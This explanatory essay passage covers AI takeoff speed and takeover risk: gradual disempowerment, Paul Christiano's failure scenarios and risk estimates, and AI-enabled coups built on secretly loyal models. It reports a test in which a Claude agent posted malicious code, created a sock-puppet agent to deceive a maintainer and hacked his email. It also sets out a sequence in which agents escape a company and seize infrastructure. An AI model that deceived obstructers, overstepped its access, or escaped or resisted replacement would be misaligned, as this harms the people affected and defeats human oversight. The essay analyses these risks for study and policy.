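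Repair is even slower in biology. In January 2020, Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, but American regulators didn't authorise any vaccine against the disease until December. Most of the delay came from trials and manufacturing. Air filters and protective masks suit Buterin's plan well because they can work against a new virus, but people have to make and install them before an outbreak. Damage to a power grid can also last long after an attack, since large transformers often take more than a year to replace. A successful seizure of power may leave nobody able to reverse it.

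Resilience therefore works best against attacks that are frequent, limited and similar enough for people to learn from. A fast takeoff would leave less time to learn and might make the first serious attack decisive. Buterin responded to this risk in a follow-up essay in January 2025, suggesting that the world might need a way to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. Pachocki, who has a similar concern about speed, wants strong AI for defence but wrote that this need must not "become an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

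### Losing influence without a takeover

So far, slower progress has looked safer because it gives defenders and regulators time. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could still lose control permanently if AI improved in small steps, no system tried to seize power and each one did what its owner asked. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work.
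2. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most of that work, and organisations that keep people in charge lose to those that don't.
3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them.
4. Each institution uses its influence to weaken the others' ties to people, until people can no longer change the outcome.

In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. Consumers can steer the economy largely because they earn money from work. Governments also depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits to today's oil states, which need little tax from their citizens and have less reason to listen to them.

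Redistribution would help with poverty but could make this dependence worse. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would rely on the state for their living while the state no longer relied on them. Culture could drift too. Harmful ideologies have always needed living followers, so an ideology that harms its followers too much dies out. AI systems that produce and spread ideas would remove this limit.

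The change might be hard to notice because living standards could keep rising. If the economy grew tenfold while labour's share fell from 60 to 12 percent, workers would earn twice as much in total. Few people would see that as an emergency, though workers would have lost most of their economic influence. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the absolute version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

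No market-based form of distribution prevents this. People with a personal AGI would still have reason to let it make the decisions it makes better than they do. Competition between developers is the best check against a single winner, but it would probably speed up the process, because competition pushes organisations to replace people.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, questions whether people would let a gradual slide into catastrophe happen. He objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and show no meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise, countries to take different paths and some trends to reverse. Expecting very advanced AI may even lead people to cause upheaval before it arrives.

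The argument for gradual disempowerment is probably weakest on the question of resistance. Kulveit and colleagues expect some, but they think companies would use their growing wealth to shape laws and opinion, and that governments with AI police could prevent protests. Those obstacles become serious mostly after people have lost much of their power. Earlier, workers can still strike and voters can still elect someone who will tax or restrict AI. A ten-year takeoff would include at least two national elections in most democracies, while a one-year takeoff might include none. However, a country that protected human jobs could fall behind one that didn't, so resistance might have to succeed in several powerful countries at once. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect resistance, but not to expect it to succeed.

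### Christiano's warnings

Paul Christiano described a similar failure in 2019, in *What failure looks like*. Training makes AI good at achieving what people can measure, but much of what they care about is hard to measure. For example, it is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to raise profits than to make something valuable. If AI pursued such measures well enough across a whole economy, the numbers would improve while people gradually lost the ability to steer it. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper", and thought failure would probably not look like a sudden attack by a malicious AI.

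In the other half of his account, training might also produce systems that try to gain influence, because systems that do so often perform well. They would cooperate while that was useful to them. Then a war, a cyberattack or some other shock could make many of them fail at once, in a world that no longer worked without them. So a takeoff can be gradual for years and still end abruptly. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that people couldn't simply reverse course. Once they had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they would have no other workforce, and the AI workers could stop anyone who tried to replace them.

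The slow half of this account faces the same objection as gradual disempowerment, which is that people may notice bad results even when the statistics look good. The sudden half requires many systems to fail together. That would be less likely if developers worked independently and used different methods, but they copy one another's methods and train on one another's outputs, so their systems may share the same faults.

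There is now some evidence of the behaviour that worried him. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports Christiano's description of a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub to complete its task. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent created a second agent that posed as a user and supported the request. It also hacked the maintainer's email. This shows that a model may deceive people who obstruct a goal it was given, but not that the model wanted lasting influence of its own.

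Christiano's view of the timing has changed far more than his view of the danger. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff who warned in September of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In Toronto that November, he defined an AI takeover as one where AI systems with their own goals run the world and even a president could not stop them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

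In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the risk of a takeover in the next twelve months closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers took no precautions that would slow them down much. He also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply that superintelligence built without such precautions would lead to a takeover more than 30 percent of the time. The estimates are one person's judgement, and he was speaking as a private citizen, but he reached them after years of arguing that takeoff would be slower.

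*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the sequence Christiano fears. Automated research leads to an intelligence explosion inside a company. A group of AI agents there gains control of the company and copies itself outside it. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the government.

The number of copies is the most doubtful part of the scenario. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's entire computing capacity could do the work of about 20 million expert researchers, so a billion copies at that level would need 50 times as much. Escaped agents could seize other companies' chips, but they would have to do it before the owners cut the power. More efficient software could also make up the difference. That would take about three and a half years if efficiency doubled every 7.6 months, but less than six months if it doubled every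 month. The scenario is therefore much more plausible in a fast takeoff, so Christiano's warning applies mostly to that case.

As an immediate step, Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, wants developers to stop improving training algorithms until they can keep them secret, which he thinks would take months, possibly six to twelve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. A developer that slowed down for safety could then lose its methods to a thief who didn't. Christiano's proposal contrasts with OpenAI's 2015 plan to publish its research so that nobody would dominate. He admits that few people share his view.

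### Seizing power with obedient AI

Aligned AI could also help a small group of people take over. A coup normally needs many helpers, and they can refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempted coup collapsed within three days. Ball argues that all governments have likewise always depended on the willing cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers. He fears that autonomous weapons and tax revenue from data centres could end that dependence.

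Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analysed how this might happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at a developer could build secret loyalties into models that the army or government later adopts, and those models might pass the loyalties on to their successors. Or a few people could have exclusive use of AI that plans, hacks and designs weapons far better than anyone else's, and act before their opponents had anything comparable.

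A fast takeoff makes exclusive access to advanced AI more likely, while a gradual one gives plotters years to spread secretly loyal systems through the armed forces. Either way, the plotters eventually need physical force to seize places like parliament, so they depend on soldiers who still obey or on an army that has already handed its weapons to AI. Armies usually take years to buy and deploy new weapons, which gives legislators time to insist that no automated force answers to one person. This protection weakens a little with each new system an army automates, even if nobody is planning a coup.

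Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI to refuse to help with a seizure of power, let auditors search models for secret loyalties, and give several institutions access to the most capable systems. Ordinary alignment is not enough to prevent a seizure of power, because a plotter wants an AI that follows instructions. A coup could also make an AI takeover more likely, because the plotters would have to trust their AI with enormous power while excluding most of the people who might notice if it had aims of its own.

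### What can wait for superintelligence

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that developers can leave some of these problems for aligned superintelligence to solve, but not others. A problem can't wait if it arrives before aligned superintelligence does, or if the opportunity to deal with it closes first. Some early work is also worthwhile because it brings superintelligent help sooner, improves that help or gives more people access to it.

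The table applies these tests to several problems.

| Problem | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most scientific and engineering puzzles | Yes, though delay has a cost | A superintelligence could solve them later, probably better |
| Defence against engineered diseases | No | Weaker AI could help attackers first |
| Reform of slow government institutions | No | New laws and agencies can take years |
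| Agreements to share power | No | The eventual winner will have less reason to agree |
| Rights of digital beings | The details can | Early laws and business practices could be hard to reverse |
| Ownership of resources in space | The details can | The first to arrive might claim almost everything |

The case for acting early is clearest for power-sharing agreements. If two developers each have an even chance of winning everything, both may prefer a guaranteed half. If one later has a 90 percent chance, it will demand much more than half or refuse to negotiate. The leading American companies are now close enough that none can be confident of winning, so this is a good time to bargain.

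Waiting also assumes that whoever controls superintelligence will let others use it. A government that used it to stay in power could deny its opponents any help, however well the system followed instructions. The paper therefore recommends settling some questions of access in advance. Governments could remove rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use advanced AI, and developers could build tools that help people negotiate and make decisions before the fastest changes begin.

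The paper also proposes spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across several democracies. This would address a problem that remains even with cheap access and open weights, which leave computing power with the leading developer. If a company or foreign government tried to use AI chips to seize control, a country that hosted a large share of the world's supply could cut off their electricity, as long as it acted while the AI still needed those chips.
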